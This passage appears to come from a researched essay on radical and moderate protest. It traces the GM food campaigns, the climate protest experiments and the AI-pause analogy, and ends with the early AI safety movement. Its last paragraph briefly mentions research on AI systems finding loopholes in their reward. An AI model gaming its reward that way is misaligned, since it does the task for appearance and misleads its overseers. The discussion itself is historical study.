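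In January 1977 the board recommended that the research go ahead under rules slightly stricter than the NIH's, and the Cambridge council turned them into an ordinance. (The National Library of Medicine says that none of the local controls proposed in the 1970s became law, but Cambridge's did.) The ordinance was close to what Asilomar had proposed, except that residents had made the decision and it covered companies as well as universities. The rules did not stop the biotechnology company Biogen from setting up in the city in 1982.

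In 1983 Jeremy Rifkin, a Washington activist and writer, and his Foundation on Economic Trends sued the NIH for allowing University of California scientists to test bacteria that they had altered to protect potatoes from frost. The test required releasing the bacteria outdoors, so the scientists could not rely on containment. Rifkin argued that the NIH had skipped the environmental review that federal law required. A judge halted the test in 1984, and an appeals court upheld the halt the next year.

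Rifkin objected more broadly to companies redesigning living things at all, but no court could rule on that. His lawsuits forced reviews and delays, but field tests of such bacteria went ahead in California in 1987. Intruders pulled up many of the plants at one site the night before. By then the Reagan administration had decided that existing agencies could regulate genetic engineering under existing laws. In 1992 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decided that food needed no special label merely because it came from a GM plant.

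The FDA's decision prompted the movement's most famous label, "Frankenfood". Paul Lewis, an English professor at Boston College, wrote to the *New York Times* in June 1992 that if companies wanted to sell "Frankenfood", perhaps it was time for the villagers to light their torches.

### Why Europe turned against GM food

British shoppers at first accepted GM food. Two supermarket chains introduced a tomato paste made from GM tomatoes in 1995 and 1996, with little trouble. In *The 'Great GM Food Debate'*, a study for the British Parliament, Durant and Lindsey (2000) attribute the later change in attitudes to two events in 1996.

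The first concerned bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease. In March, after years of official reassurance about beef, the health minister told Parliament that infected beef was the likely source of a new, fatal human brain disease. BSE had no connection with genetic engineering, but it damaged public confidence in the people who vouched for the safety of both beef and genetically engineered food. In January 1999, as the British press began to cover GM food, a quarter of newspaper articles about it also mentioned BSE.

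The second was the arrival that autumn of American soya and maize shipments that mixed GM and conventional crops. Soya goes into many processed foods, so shoppers who had been able to choose whether to buy a labelled GM tomato paste would soon be eating GM ingredients without knowing it. This drew consumer organisations and organic farmers, as well as environmentalists, into the opposition.

In *Go Mobilize*, an Effective Altruism Forum study of what these protests imply for AI, Harrison reports that opposition rose between 1996 and 1999 from 46 to 65 percent in France, from 51 to 81 percent in Greece and from 33 to 51 percent in Britain. Americans had no BSE case at home until December 2003 and had less reason to distrust their food regulators. Still, when Gallup asked about biotechnology in food and farming, Americans divided evenly, with 45 percent on each side, while Britons opposed it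 by 54 percent to 40. A nine-point gap in opposition seems too small to explain why Europe stopped approving GM crops while the United States planted them on most of its soya land.

Political institutions probably explain more of the difference between Europe and the United States. A European national government could ban a crop that the EU had approved, and several did so in 1997. Green parties were in government in several countries, including France and Germany. American opponents had no equivalent allies in office, and they faced federal agencies that had already accepted GM crops in principle. American policy changed little even after activists found StarLink, a GM maize approved only for animal feed, in taco shells in 2000 and companies recalled the products.

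Retailers were also more exposed to food scandals in Europe. British supermarkets sold much of their food under their own names, so they would be blamed for any scandal, and GM ingredients offered their customers no obvious benefit. Iceland, a frozen-food chain, removed GM ingredients from its own-brand products in the spring of 1998, and the other large chains followed within about a year. Harrison credits leafleting and media campaigns by Friends of the Earth for the change, but also points out that the national bans came before the supermarkets acted.

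In *Fighting for the Future of Food* (2010), which draws on interviews and archives, Schurman and Munro argue that activists made a real difference and that the companies' own conduct helped them. Companies such as Monsanto, the largest seller of GM seed, had concentrated on American farmers, regulators and Wall Street investors and given little thought to the people who would eat the food. Schurman and Munro contend that executives and activists lived in separate cultural worlds and found each other's logic obnoxious. If the companies had listened more and been more willing to change their products, the technology might have fared better.

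This is plausible but hard to test, because we can't observe how a humbler Monsanto would have fared. In her review of *Fighting for the Future of Food*, Messer, who had interviewed scientists in the field for a decade, thinks the book's categories leave out evidence that does not fit them. Many of those scientists sincerely believed they were working to end hunger. If so, much of the companies' failure to listen came from conviction, which public relations would not have changed.

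The book's best evidence of activist influence comes from the United States, even though activists there had failed to change the law. Monsanto stopped selling GM potatoes in the country and dropped GM wheat before it reached the market, because food companies and farmers feared losing customers at home and abroad, including in Europe.

### "Frankenfood" and its rivals

Opponents of GM food used several frames at once, and each pointed to a different remedy.

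| Frame | Who was to blame | Remedy that followed | Typical users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food safety | Regulators who trusted industry | Independent tests, labels, a pause | Consumer groups, newspapers |
| Corporate control | Monsanto and a few rivals | Boycotts, keeping products out | Anti-corporate and development groups |
| Farmers' independence | Seed patents and contracts | Protection for organic and small farms | Organic and small farmers' groups |
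| "Frankenfood" | Scientists who crossed natural limits | Refusing the technology | Tabloids, protesters |

The coalition held because nearly everyone in it could support labels and a temporary halt without agreeing on the remedy in the last column. Activists spoke of a "right to know" and a "right to choose", which connected the groups' frames in the way Snow and colleagues call frame bridging. A shopper worried about allergies and a campaigner worried about Monsanto could both use these phrases without having to persuade each other.

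"Frankenfood" and its variants became prominent in Britain in February 1999. William Hague, the Conservative opposition leader, called for a halt, and about twenty scientists signed a letter in *The Guardian* supporting Arpad Pusztai, whose unpublished experiments suggested that GM potatoes harmed rats. When Prime Minister Tony Blair said GM food was safe to eat, the *Daily Mirror* called him "The Prime Monster". Durant and Lindsey found that newspapers' use of such language depended on whether they were campaigning against GM food, not on whether they were tabloids. Specialist science and technology reporters wrote no more than 15 percent of the news stories at any stage.

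The label "Frankenstein food" cannot have created the opposition. MORI's *GM Food Opposition Continues* (2003) gives figures from a series of British polls in which half the public opposed GM food as early as December 1996. By June 2003 opposition had fallen to 46 percent and support from 31 to 14 percent. Editors took up the label because they judged, probably correctly, that their readers already agreed with it. It may have made opponents feel more strongly, but the polls show strong opposition rising from 26 to 37 percent by June 1998, before the worst headlines.

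It also lost the movement some support among people who cared about science. In Prospect's *Against anti-science* (1999), a writer who had backed Friends of the Earth from the early 1970s "until recently" compared anti-GM campaigners to the American religious right. The companies' most useful response was to call the campaigners "anti-science," and the label has lasted because most scientists regard the approved GM foods as safe.

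Campaigners won a more specific concession when they used a more specific label. In 1998 they gave the name "Terminator" to a patented method of making crops produce sterile seed, which would have stopped farmers from saving seed to plant the next year. In October 1999 Monsanto promised not to sell the method. The company gave up little, because the method was years from use.

### The Norfolk maize field

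Early on 26 July 1999, Greenpeace activists cut down part of a field of GM maize at Lyng in Norfolk, England. Their leader was Lord Melchett, Greenpeace's executive director and a former Labour minister. They wore white overalls, brought journalists, and meant to return the crop to the company that owned it. The farmer and his brothers drove tractors at the activists' machinery, and police arrested all 28 activists.

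The maize belonged to a government experiment on how the weedkillers used with GM crops affected wildlife. The Independent's *Greenpeace GM crop attack declared legal* reports that the Royal Society for the Protection of Birds and English Nature, the government's conservation adviser, supported the experiment because it might produce evidence against growing GM crops commercially. Greenpeace thought the experiment's pollen was itself the danger. It was more radical than these two groups in both its tactics and its demands. Friends of the Earth and the Soil Association, which represents organic farming, reportedly had private doubts about the raid.

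A jury cleared the activists of theft in April 2000 but could not agree on criminal damage. A second jury acquitted them at a retrial that September. English law allows people to damage property to protect other property, and the jurors accepted that the activists had been protecting neighbouring crops from GM pollen. The president of the National Farmers' Union called the verdict "perverse". An agricultural lawyer told Farmers Weekly, in *GM acquittal sets no precedent*, that another jury could decide differently.

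The polls show little sign of a radical flank effect in either direction. The MORI series has no reading between June 1998, when 58 percent of people opposed GM food, and February 2003, when 56 percent did, so a short-lived backlash or boost could have gone unrecorded. Most of the movement in opinion had already happened. According to BioWorld (1998), a leaked survey for Monsanto found that the share of Britons who considered GM food unacceptable rose from 38 to 51 percent in the year to September 1998, despite the company's £1 million advertising campaign. MORI's *Public Attitudes Towards Genetic Engineering* (1998) reported that 77 percent wanted a ban on growing GM crops until someone had assessed their effects, though an anti-GM group had commissioned the poll and the question mentioned a similar French ban.

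The supermarkets had also withdrawn GM ingredients before the raid. Moderates were already winning when Greenpeace attacked the trial, so the later restrictions are weak evidence that the attack helped them.

Crop destruction hindered GM field trials mainly by raising their costs. Harrison reports that trials in Europe fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002. He also reports that activists carried out 33 of 50 British attacks covertly, which suggests that they cared more about stopping the trials than about publicity. But companies also had less reason to test crops that Europe might never let them sell, so the attacks can explain only part of the fall.

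The British government continued its experiment despite the raid and the verdict, and the results came out in October 2003. Fields of GM beet and oilseed rape had fewer weeds, seeds and insects than conventional fields, while fields of GM maize had more. That summer the government had held a national debate, with more than 650 public meetings, in which most participants were hostile to GM crops. Opinion was less certain in MORI's representative sample in June, with 46 percent opposed and 33 percent undecided.

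In March 2004 ministers approved one GM maize with conditions, and its owner, Bayer, withdrew it within weeks. The most useful evidence for restricting GM crops had come from the trials that Greenpeace tried to stop, so in this case the moderates' strategy of letting the trials run served the cause better than the radicals' strategy.

### Labels and the approval halt

Labelling was the opponents' most moderate demand, since companies could still sell GM food. An EU rule that took effect in September 1998 required labels on food from the imported GM soya and maize if tests could detect altered DNA or protein. Highly refined products, such as soya oil, usually needed no label.

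The EU approved no new GM crop between October 1998 and May 2004. No law imposed this de facto moratorium. A new crop needed the support of enough national governments, or a Commission willing to approve it without them. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block new approvals until the EU had stricter rules for labelling and tracing GM products, and the Commission chose not to override them. Harrison dates the halt to 1999–2002, but approvals did not resume until 2004.

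Five governments used the more drastic measure, holding back approvals, to obtain the more moderate one, labelling and tracing. In 2003 the EU adopted rules requiring labels on food and animal feed made from GM crops, even if no altered DNA remained, with an allowance of 0.9 percent for accidental mixing. The rules applied from April 2004, and in May the Commission approved a GM sweetcorn for import. By then the United States, Canada and Argentina had complained to the World Trade Organization, which ruled in 2006 that the halt had caused undue delay.

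The pressure for labels came from inside governments. Crop trampling may have made the issue harder for ministers to ignore, but there is little evidence that the five governments would have acted differently without it. National vetoes, Green ministers and nervous supermarkets better explain their decisions.

Labelling was less moderate in practice than on paper, because European retailers avoided products that would need the label and very few reached the shelves. Farmers kept importing GM soya to feed their animals, and the meat and milk from those animals needed no label. According to Harrison, GM crops covered about 0.1 million hectares in Europe and more than 70 million in the United States in 2018.

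American campaigners for labels had no such leverage. Oregon voters rejected a labelling measure in 2002 by more than two to one, after food and biotechnology companies spent heavily against it. In 2016 Congress passed a weaker national disclosure rule, which overrode a state law in Vermont.

### Harrison's comparison with an AI pause

Harrison, who discloses that he has taken part in AI protests, asked whether protests could bring about an American pause in AI development within about five years. He spent 70 to 80 hours on the history of GM crops and surveyed six expert historians. In 2023 he concluded that the European case shows a pause is possible, but that it would be difficult in the short term because protesters lacked allies in power. By 2026, a ban on superintelligence had sponsors in Congress.

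He draws several encouraging parallels with AI. GM crops were a profitable new technology with powerful owners, and no disaster had discredited them. Small protests won wide coverage, and opinion changed within about three years. He advises AI groups to focus less on the probability of extinction and more on injustice, such as a few executives taking risks on everyone's behalf. Anti-GM activists had a specific company to target, Monsanto, which they called "Monsatan", while AI protesters tended to blame an arms race, which they could not picket. He also suggests allying with artists and advises against sabotaging the supply of computer chips.

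The advice about injustice fits Benford and Snow's account of diagnosis, but the GM case supports it only weakly. European opinion moved most when BSE and unlabelled soya made the subject about the food people ate at home. Activists had cast the same companies as villains since the 1980s, with little effect.

One of Harrison's reasons for optimism was weak even in 2023. He argued that the biotechnology lobby of the 1990s had probably outspent the AI lobby of 2023, but warned that this could change quickly. By his own figures, the large technology companies investing in frontier AI were already worth almost $5 trillion together, while Monsanto was worth a little over $25 billion in the late 1990s.

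Harrison acknowledges that the analogy between GM food and AI fails in several places. GM food offered shoppers almost nothing they would miss, but many people use AI every day. Supermarkets could switch to conventional soya at modest cost, whereas AI developers were deliberately losing money and could ignore a boycott. Each European government could refuse a crop, but an American state that restricted AI training might lose the companies to Texas. There was also little geopolitical rivalry over maize, unlike AI.

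The two halts differ most seriously in what they would have to achieve. The European moratorium kept GM crops out of European fields while farmers elsewhere planted them on a vast scale. That satisfied shoppers who did not want to eat them, but a regional halt on AI would not satisfy someone who fears that a superintelligent system built anywhere could kill people everywhere. Harrison replies that the United States could impose a pause alone for a time because it controls much of the necessary hardware. That may be right, but the history of GM crops provides no evidence either way, since no government tried to stop the development of that technology.

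Harrison picked GM crops partly because the protests succeeded, so the case can't show how often such protests fail. *Efficacy of AI Activism* (Harrison, 2023) also covers other technologies, but he spent only two to four hours researching each. When readers of his main study objected that Europe had over-regulated GM crops, he agreed, though he considers the concerns about AI more legitimate. The techniques that moved European opinion worked whether or not the fears were justified.

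## 2010s to 2026: climate protest and experiments on radical flanks

Nobody can observe how moderates in the GM food debate or the civil rights movement would have fared without the radicals. Since the 2010s, researchers who study climate protest have tried to address this problem. Some measured how news coverage changed as a radical campaign grew, while others surveyed the same people before and after a protest or ran experiments that randomly assigned who read about radicals. Their results conflict, but the reasons are easier to find than in the historical cases because the researchers recorded what they showed people and what they asked.

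### The fossil fuel divestment campaign

In 2012 the American writer Bill McKibben called the fossil fuel industry "Public Enemy Number One" in *Rolling Stone*. His climate group, 350.org, then organised students to press their universities to sell investments in fossil fuel companies. Until then, most climate campaigners had asked for controls on carbon across the economy, without treating one industry as the enemy.

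The campaign did the companies little financial harm. Five years later, few universities had sold their holdings and share prices had barely reacted. Todd Schifeling and Andrew Hoffman, two management scholars, studied whether it had changed the public argument instead. The University of Michigan's *A seemingly symbolic action shifted the climate change debate* describes how they collected about 42,000 articles on climate change that 300 newspapers published between 2011 and 2015. They used text analysis to map the main people, groups and issues as a network, with issues the press treats as mainstream near the centre and marginal ones at the edge. According to Vox (2017), they first tracked mentions of McKibben, 350.org and divestment, then looked at how the rest of the map changed.

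Traditionally liberal climate issues moved towards the centre, and their scores rose by 97 percent on average. The score for a carbon tax, which McKibben's campaign was not asking for, rose by 134 percent. Schifeling and Hoffman add in The Conversation that the campaign helped bring in terms such as "stranded assets", meaning oil fields and power plants that lose their value because rules or markets stop companies from using them. Business magazines, insurers and the governor of the Bank of England took up these terms. They recast McKibben's moral accusation as a warning about financial risk, which bankers could repeat without joining a movement.

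The study is good evidence that the debate changed, but weaker evidence that McKibben changed it. Hurricane Sandy flooded New York in October 2012, the Obama administration described its planned power plant rules as limits on "carbon pollution", and governments spent 2015 preparing for the Paris climate conference. Any of these could have pushed severe weather, carbon pollution or a carbon tax towards the centre of the map, and we cannot observe what the American press would have published without McKibben. Greater prominence also does not imply greater support, since an editorial attacking a carbon tax still puts the tax in the news. Congress did not pass a carbon tax, and voters in Washington state rejected a carbon tax in 2016 and a carbon fee in 2018.

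McKibben's campaign was radical mainly in its demand, and it mostly used the methods of ordinary student politics. Officials seem to notice demands of this kind. Russell Train, who ran the US Environmental Protection Agency in the 1970s, thanked God for the uncompromising environmentalist David Brower, because "he makes it so easy for the rest of us to be reasonable". There is probably a limit, since Schifeling and Hoffman found that Naomi Klein's more extreme calls to "shred capitalism" had far less effect on the debate than divestment did.

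### Testing tactics against demands

The text study could not separate the effect of a radical demand from that of radical tactics. Simpson and colleagues designed two experiments to do so, with 2,772 American participants in all.

The first experiment had 1,116 participants, recruited to include equal numbers of Republicans, Democrats and independents. Each read one of four randomly assigned descriptions of an invented animal rights group. The group wanted either better conditions on factory farms or a complete end to the human use of animals. It either held marches and teach-ins, or blocked traffic, poured slaughtered animals' blood and entrails on streets and meat trucks and, in some cases, advocated violence against farmers. Everyone then read the same description of a second group, People Against Cruelty to Animals, which held peaceful demonstrations. They rated this second group.

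Support for the peaceful group averaged 5.25 on a seven-point scale when the first group had used radical tactics, and 5.01 when it had not. A radical demand from the first group did not reliably change that support, although people identified somewhat more with the peaceful group after reading one.

The second experiment repeated the test with 1,656 people and the climate movement. Simpson and colleagues preregistered it, publishing their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data. The first group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years or to end all fossil fuel use within one year. Its members either marched peacefully or damaged company property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars. The second group, which was the same for all participants, lobbied governments, ran petitions and trained local people. The table gives average support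 for this second group on a 100-point scale.

| First group's tactics | First group's demand was moderate | First group's demand was radical |
|---|---|---|
| Peaceful | 68.4 | 70.2 |
| Violent or destructive | 73.5 | 72.8 |

The values in the lower row are higher than those in the upper row in both columns. That difference is statistically reliable, but the difference between the columns is not. Radical tactics also made people somewhat more willing to sign the moderate group's petition or go to its events, while the demand affected none of the measures.

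Simpson and colleagues suspect that the public finds a group's tactics more informative than its demands because the tactics have already happened, whereas the group can word its demands to look good. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it.

In both experiments, radical tactics raised average support for the moderate group by only about a seventh of a standard deviation, which is small compared with how much participants' support varied. In the first experiment, they lowered support for the group that used them by nearly a full point on the seven-point scale, about four times the moderates' gain. People in the peaceful conditions read about two moderate groups, so the experiments compare a movement that has a radical flank to one that has an extra moderate group instead.

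The results fit the contrast effect. After reading about radical tactics, people rated the moderate group's tactics as less radical and identified with the group more. But Simpson and colleagues measured these responses without manipulating them, so some people may have identified with the group because they already supported it. Part of the gain in support came from people thinking that others approved of the moderate group. After accounting for this, the remaining direct effect of radical tactics on support was negative, a sign of guilt by association.

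### Just Stop Oil and Friends of the Earth

Experiments with invented groups leave out reporters, politicians and traffic jams. The protests of Just Stop Oil, a small British group that became active in 2022, involved all three. The group demanded that the government stop licensing new oil, gas and coal projects. In November 2022 its members spent several days climbing the gantries over the M25, the motorway that circles London, and police stopped the traffic.

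Markus Ostarek, Brent Simpson (from the experiments above), Cathy Rogers and James Özden surveyed 1,415 people before and after that campaign and published the results in 2024. The Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026) reports that support for Friends of the Earth, a large, much more moderate group, rose from 50.4 to 53.7 percent. The fund gives money to disruptive climate groups, so it has a reason to favour this result. According to Energy Monitor, the researchers found that people who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also became more supportive of moderate organisations.

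A 3.3-point rise between two separate polls of this size would be within the margin of error. Interviewing the same people twice makes the rise more credible because it removes differences between samples. A bigger difficulty is that everyone in Britain lived through the same week, so there was no comparison group that missed the protests. The United Nations climate summit in Egypt opened just before the blockades and continued after them, so someone who followed climate news closely that month could have learned more about Just Stop Oil and warmed to Friends of the Earth without one causing the other.

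Support for an organisation is also different from support for a policy. The best evidence on support for the policy that Just Stop Oil wanted comes from *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* (Berglund, Davis and Finnerty, 2026), which gathered three years of newspaper coverage and opinion polls. Two of the three researchers disclose that they have belonged to other civil disobedience climate groups.

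In May 2023 more Britons supported a ban on new oil and gas licences than opposed one. By July opponents outnumbered supporters, and in a poll at the end of that month 42 percent thought it right to issue new licences and 27 percent thought it wrong. By February 2025 supporters of a ban were ahead again, by about the same margin as in May 2023. Just Stop Oil was disrupting Wimbledon and the Ashes cricket series in the summer of 2023, so polls from that summer alone could suggest that the protests had turned people against the policy.

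Berglund and colleagues think this is unlikely. The people who changed their minds were mostly Conservative voters, and the Conservative government was then arguing that Britain needed its own oil and gas after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Few people knew what Just Stop Oil wanted, either. In a small survey that July, 83 percent of 250 people had heard of the group, but only 17 people could describe its demand reasonably accurately. Concern about climate change barely moved over the three years. An earlier survey by Özden and Sam Glover on British protests in 2022 also found no loss of support for climate policies.

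The protests probably drew attention more than they changed opinion. British newspapers published 106 articles that mentioned oil or gas licences in March 2023 and 1,304 in August. The rise followed the growth in coverage of Just Stop Oil. Energy Monitor also reports that mentions of insulation in the print media doubled after Insulate Britain blocked roads in 2021. Both main parties took public positions on new licences, and the Labour government elected in 2024 went ahead with a ban. Berglund and colleagues say it is impossible to know whether any party would have acted differently without the protests. They also judge that surveys around real events support the radical flank effect only "to a very small extent".

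### Experiments in which moderates gained less

Dasch and colleagues ran their two experiments before Simpson and colleagues had published. Critics of radical tactics sometimes cite these experiments, but the results are mixed. In the first, 485 British people read an invented newspaper article about two student groups protesting against a university's cuts to its sustainable food. Both groups were peaceful in some versions and violent in others. In the rest, the larger group was peaceful, while the smaller one harassed people who showed no interest in its petition and held a demonstration that injured a security guard. On a seven-point scale, support for the peaceful group was 4.12 when it appeared beside the violent one and 3.36 beside another peaceful group. The difference is half a standard deviation, more than three times the effect in the American experiments.

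In the second experiment, 455 Americans read about two groups that wanted to ban fracking in a county in Utah. Support for the peaceful group was only slightly higher when the other group was violent (3.83 against 3.56), and the difference could easily be due to chance. This time the violent group did worse beside a peaceful one, scoring 1.91 against 2.70 when both groups were violent. But people who already cared about the environment supported the peaceful group significantly more when the other group was violent.

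One difference between the two articles may explain the results. The American one said that the two groups had been a single organisation until they split over tactics, while the British one mentioned no shared past. Dasch and colleagues suggest this explanation but did not test it. If they are right, moderates benefit less from contrast with radicals when the public knows the two groups used to be colleagues. Such a shared past is common in small movements.

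The clearest negative result comes from a French experiment reported in *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* (Fuller and colleagues, 2025). A representative sample of 8,001 people saw either no protest or one of four: a peaceful march, an office occupation, a blockade of public transport or damage to infrastructure. The extreme protests reduced support for the group responsible, willingness to join the climate movement and support for policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies. These losses grew as the protests became more extreme, and there was no sign that a more moderate climate group gained support. With a sample this size, a gain like the one Simpson and colleagues measured should have been visible.

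The most consistent result in this research is that radical protest reduces support for the radicals. Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff (2020) found this in all six experiments in *The activist's dilemma*, which covered movements ranging from animal rights to opposition to abortion. In five of the six, people also became less supportive of the movement's central cause. Two of these researchers later worked on the experiments in which moderates gained support. The results are compatible because the same protest can make its organisers less popular and a rival group more popular.

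The effect on the cause is less consistent. In separate studies, Jarren Nylund and colleagues had 178 Australian students and 511 British adults read about either a peaceful rally or a blockade with spray paint. Anthropocene's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) reports that people in both studies thought the blockaders less moral and supported them less. In the British study, which asked about the wider issue in more detail, reading about the blockade made people more concerned about climate change and more inclined to act on it. To the researchers' surprise, it made no difference whether the protesters had targeted a fossil fuel company or a shopping centre. Nylund suggests that people may separate activists from their cause more readily on climate than in other movements.

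Nylund's and Fuller's results are hard to reconcile fully. Nylund compared a disruptive protest with a peaceful one, while Fuller's comparison group saw no protest, but this can explain only part of the gap. Worrying about a problem is also different from supporting a tax to address it. After a blockade, someone might worry more about the climate and still resent any policy she associates with the protesters who made her late for work.

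### Labels in the news

Most people learn about protests from someone else's account. Berglund and colleagues counted the words that British newspapers used for Just Stop Oil between March 2023 and March 2025. The most common insult was "eco-zealots", which appeared in 1,353 articles that mentioned the group. The *Daily Mail* published 792 of them, almost a third of its articles about Just Stop Oil in that period.

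The tactics do not fully explain the label. During the same period, opponents of London's charge on polluting vehicles cut down enforcement cameras with electric saws, and the *Mail* called them "activists" or "vigilantes" and quoted readers who thought them heroes. Coverage also moved away from what the climate protesters wanted. The more sympathetic *Guardian* clearly stated the group's demand in 19 of 27 articles about it in April 2022, but in only two of 34 in June 2023.

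Politicians used the group's unpopularity against their rivals. Grant Shapps, the Conservative energy secretary, called Labour the "political wing of Just Stop Oil" because it opposed new licences. Labour's leaders responded by calling the protesters "pathetic". Labour won the 2024 election, but the Conservatives lost for many reasons, so the result shows little about whether Labour's distancing worked.

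Just Stop Oil's name may have affected how harshly people wanted the courts to treat protesters. In a 2023 survey, 29 percent of the public favoured prison for non-violent but disruptive protest, such as blocking a road. In July 2024 a court sentenced five Just Stop Oil activists to between four and five years over the M25 protests, and a poll that named the group found that most people approved of the sentences. The questions differed in more than the name, so the comparison is only suggestive.

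In Germany, Fridays for Future held authorised marches, while Last Generation blocked roads and damaged public buildings and artworks. The University of Hamburg's *How (radical) protest affects publics* summarises a study by Hendrik Meyer and others, which found that newspapers usually discussed Fridays for Future along with its demands, while media of every political leaning described Last Generation mainly in terms of extremism and crime.

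Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues (2026), in *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes*, then tested whether coverage of the radicals changed attitudes to the moderates. They collected 2,376 articles from eight German news outlets and 225,121 reader comments, all from 2018 to 2023. A language model rated how favourable each text was to Fridays for Future, and they checked a sample of its ratings against those of three people. Because opinion of Fridays for Future could have changed for many reasons, they compared how it changed after articles about Last Generation with how it changed after articles about Fridays for Future itself.

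The articles favoured the moderates, Fridays for Future. For every ten extra articles about the more radical Last Generation in the previous 30 days, the odds of a more favourable stance towards Fridays for Future were 20 percent higher than after ten extra articles about Fridays for Future itself. The difference arose because articles about Fridays for Future became less favourable after coverage of that group, but changed little after coverage of Last Generation. Journalists may have been tiring of the marches. The radicals seem to have spared the moderates a decline, a weaker benefit than raising their support.

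Reader comments split along political lines. Ten extra articles about Last Generation raised the odds of a favourable comment on Fridays for Future by 7 percent in the left-leaning *Die Zeit* and lowered them by 5 percent in the right-leaning *Die Welt*. Mayrhofer and colleagues found no lasting gain for the moderates. In *Die Zeit* comments, support for Fridays for Future grew half as fast with coverage of Last Generation as with coverage of Fridays for Future itself. People who comment on news sites are more political than most readers, so the split may be narrower among the public.

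Neither German study shows that changing the words would have changed readers' minds, since each newspaper has its own audience. *Do Words Matter?* (Bechtoldt, Testori and Beersma, 2026) tested this directly by giving 1,907 British participants a short news report on a moderate or a radical climate protest, in neutral or hostile wording. The participants had earned up to £2 by counting zeros in grids of numbers, and could give part of it to a climate charity. The result measures money that people actually gave up, as Haines's civil rights figures do.

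Hostile wording was associated with slightly lower donations, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.052, or 0.090 without adjusting for participants' characteristics). The study could detect a difference of about four percentage points in donation behaviour, so a smaller effect could still exist. An exploratory analysis suggested that hostile wording made moderate protests seem less acceptable, and that people who found the protest less acceptable gave less. If that holds up, moderates would have more reason than radicals to worry about hostile coverage, because many readers already find radicals' tactics unacceptable.

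### Why the studies disagree

The table compares the experiments on the outcomes that matter most here.

| Experiment | Effect on the group using extreme tactics | Effect on a moderate group | Effect on the wider cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simpson and colleagues, United States | Lost support | Small gain | No change in policy support |
| Dasch and colleagues, Britain | No clear change | Large gain | Not a main outcome |
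| Dasch and colleagues, United States | Lost support | No clear gain, except among sympathisers | Not a main outcome |
| Fuller and colleagues, France | Lost support | No gain | Less support for climate policies |
| Feinberg and colleagues, several movements | Lost support | Not a main outcome | Less support in five of six experiments |
| Nylund and colleagues, Australia and Britain | Lost support | Not a main outcome | More climate concern in the British study |

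In Dasch's experiments, the first column compares a violent group alongside a peaceful one with the same group alongside another violent one. The other experiments mostly compare extreme tactics with peaceful ones.

The design of these studies probably explains a good deal of what they find. Experiments that describe two groups one after the other make it easy to compare them. Bechtoldt and colleagues point out that people often read about one protest in a report that mentions no moderate group. Someone who reads only about a blockade has to judge the climate movement by it. Real protests also go on for months. Mayrhofer and colleagues suggest that laboratory studies capture the first reaction to an unfamiliar group, which may be mostly annoyance, and that the annoyance can fade with repetition. They cite a study of disruptive animal rights protests in which the initial damage to attitudes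 faded within months and in some respects reversed.

The evidence on tactics is more confusing. A 2025 review by Chamberlain and Madsen, as summarised by the University of Hamburg, concludes that radical flanks usually have some effect and that a negative one is more likely when there is violence. Yet in the experiments where moderates gained, activists were more violent than in most real climate protests, throwing bottles at employees' cars or injuring a guard. The experiments' descriptions clearly attributed the violence to another organisation, and no politician or columnist blamed the moderates for it. After a real attack, police, opponents and reporters would all influence whom the public blamed, so the experiments are a poor guide to how the public would react.

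Audiences also differ in their responses, though findings on how they differ conflict. Simpson and colleagues found the same effect among Republicans and Democrats, but they had invented the moderate groups, so participants had no previous opinion of them. Germans already had views on Fridays for Future, and readers of *Die Welt* disliked it before Last Generation existed. Contrast with a radical group may help a moderate group most when people have not yet formed an opinion of the moderates.

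Only one of these studies looks at officials' decisions. Grandy and Hiatt examined nearly 800 American licence applications for hydroelectric dams between 1987 and 2019, according to the University of Arkansas' *The Business and Politics of Radical Protest*. In *The Radical Flank Revisited*, they argue that the effect of a radical flank depends on how much discretion regulators have. Some American states have laws that stop regulators from adding new restrictions, so officials there cannot reward the moderates, however reasonable they look. An AI regulator whose powers come from a detailed statute could be in the same position.

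### When moderates gain on balance

Most of these studies report an average, which can hide two groups of people moving in opposite directions. A simple example with invented numbers shows how much the average depends on the size of each group.

Suppose people hear about a radical protest. Support for the moderates rises by 5 percentage points among those who see the radicals and the moderates as two separate groups, and falls by 12 points among those who see a single movement.

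- If two thirds of the 600 see two groups, the moderates gain 5 percent of 400 people, which is 20 supporters. They lose 12 percent of the other 200, which is 24, and end up 4 supporters worse off.
- If 80 percent see two groups, the moderates gain 24 supporters and lose about 14, so they are about 10 better off.

If *p* is the share who see two groups, the moderates' gains equal their losses when 5*p* = 12(1 − *p*), so *p* = 12/17, or about 71 percent. A survey taken at that point would find no overall change in support, even though the moderates had won about 21 people and lost about 21 others. Fuller found no gain in France, which could mean that gains and losses cancelled out in this way or that hardly anyone reacted.

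The break-even share depends on the relative size of the gain and the loss, and nobody has measured either for a real campaign. If support fell by only 5 points among people who see one movement, the moderates would need only half of the audience to tell the groups apart. The moderates could raise the share who see two groups by publicly distancing themselves from the radicals, while a shared label would lower it. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argues that AI moderates cannot be kept distinct from the radicals. If he is right, the share in this example would be below break-even whatever the moderates did.

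## 2015 to 2023: AI safety, AI ethics and the call for a pause

AI's critics were in two camps years before there was much of a radical flank. Both camps thought companies were releasing AI systems with too little care and wanted outsiders to be able to check the systems, but they disagreed about what the danger was. When campaigners asked for a pause in 2023, some of the sharpest objections came from people who had been calling for regulation for years.

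### Two accounts of the danger

The safety camp began with philosophers and a few rich donors. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom of Oxford University argued that machines far more capable than people could turn out extremely well or catastrophically, so researchers should work out how to control them before building them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought catastrophe was much more likely. According to Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023), Elon Musk gave $10 million in 2015 to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit co-founded by Jaan Tallinn, one of the developers of Skype. In 2016 *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by researchers at Google and elsewhere, recast the worry as engineering problems, such as how to stop a system from finding loopholes in the reward it learns to maximise.

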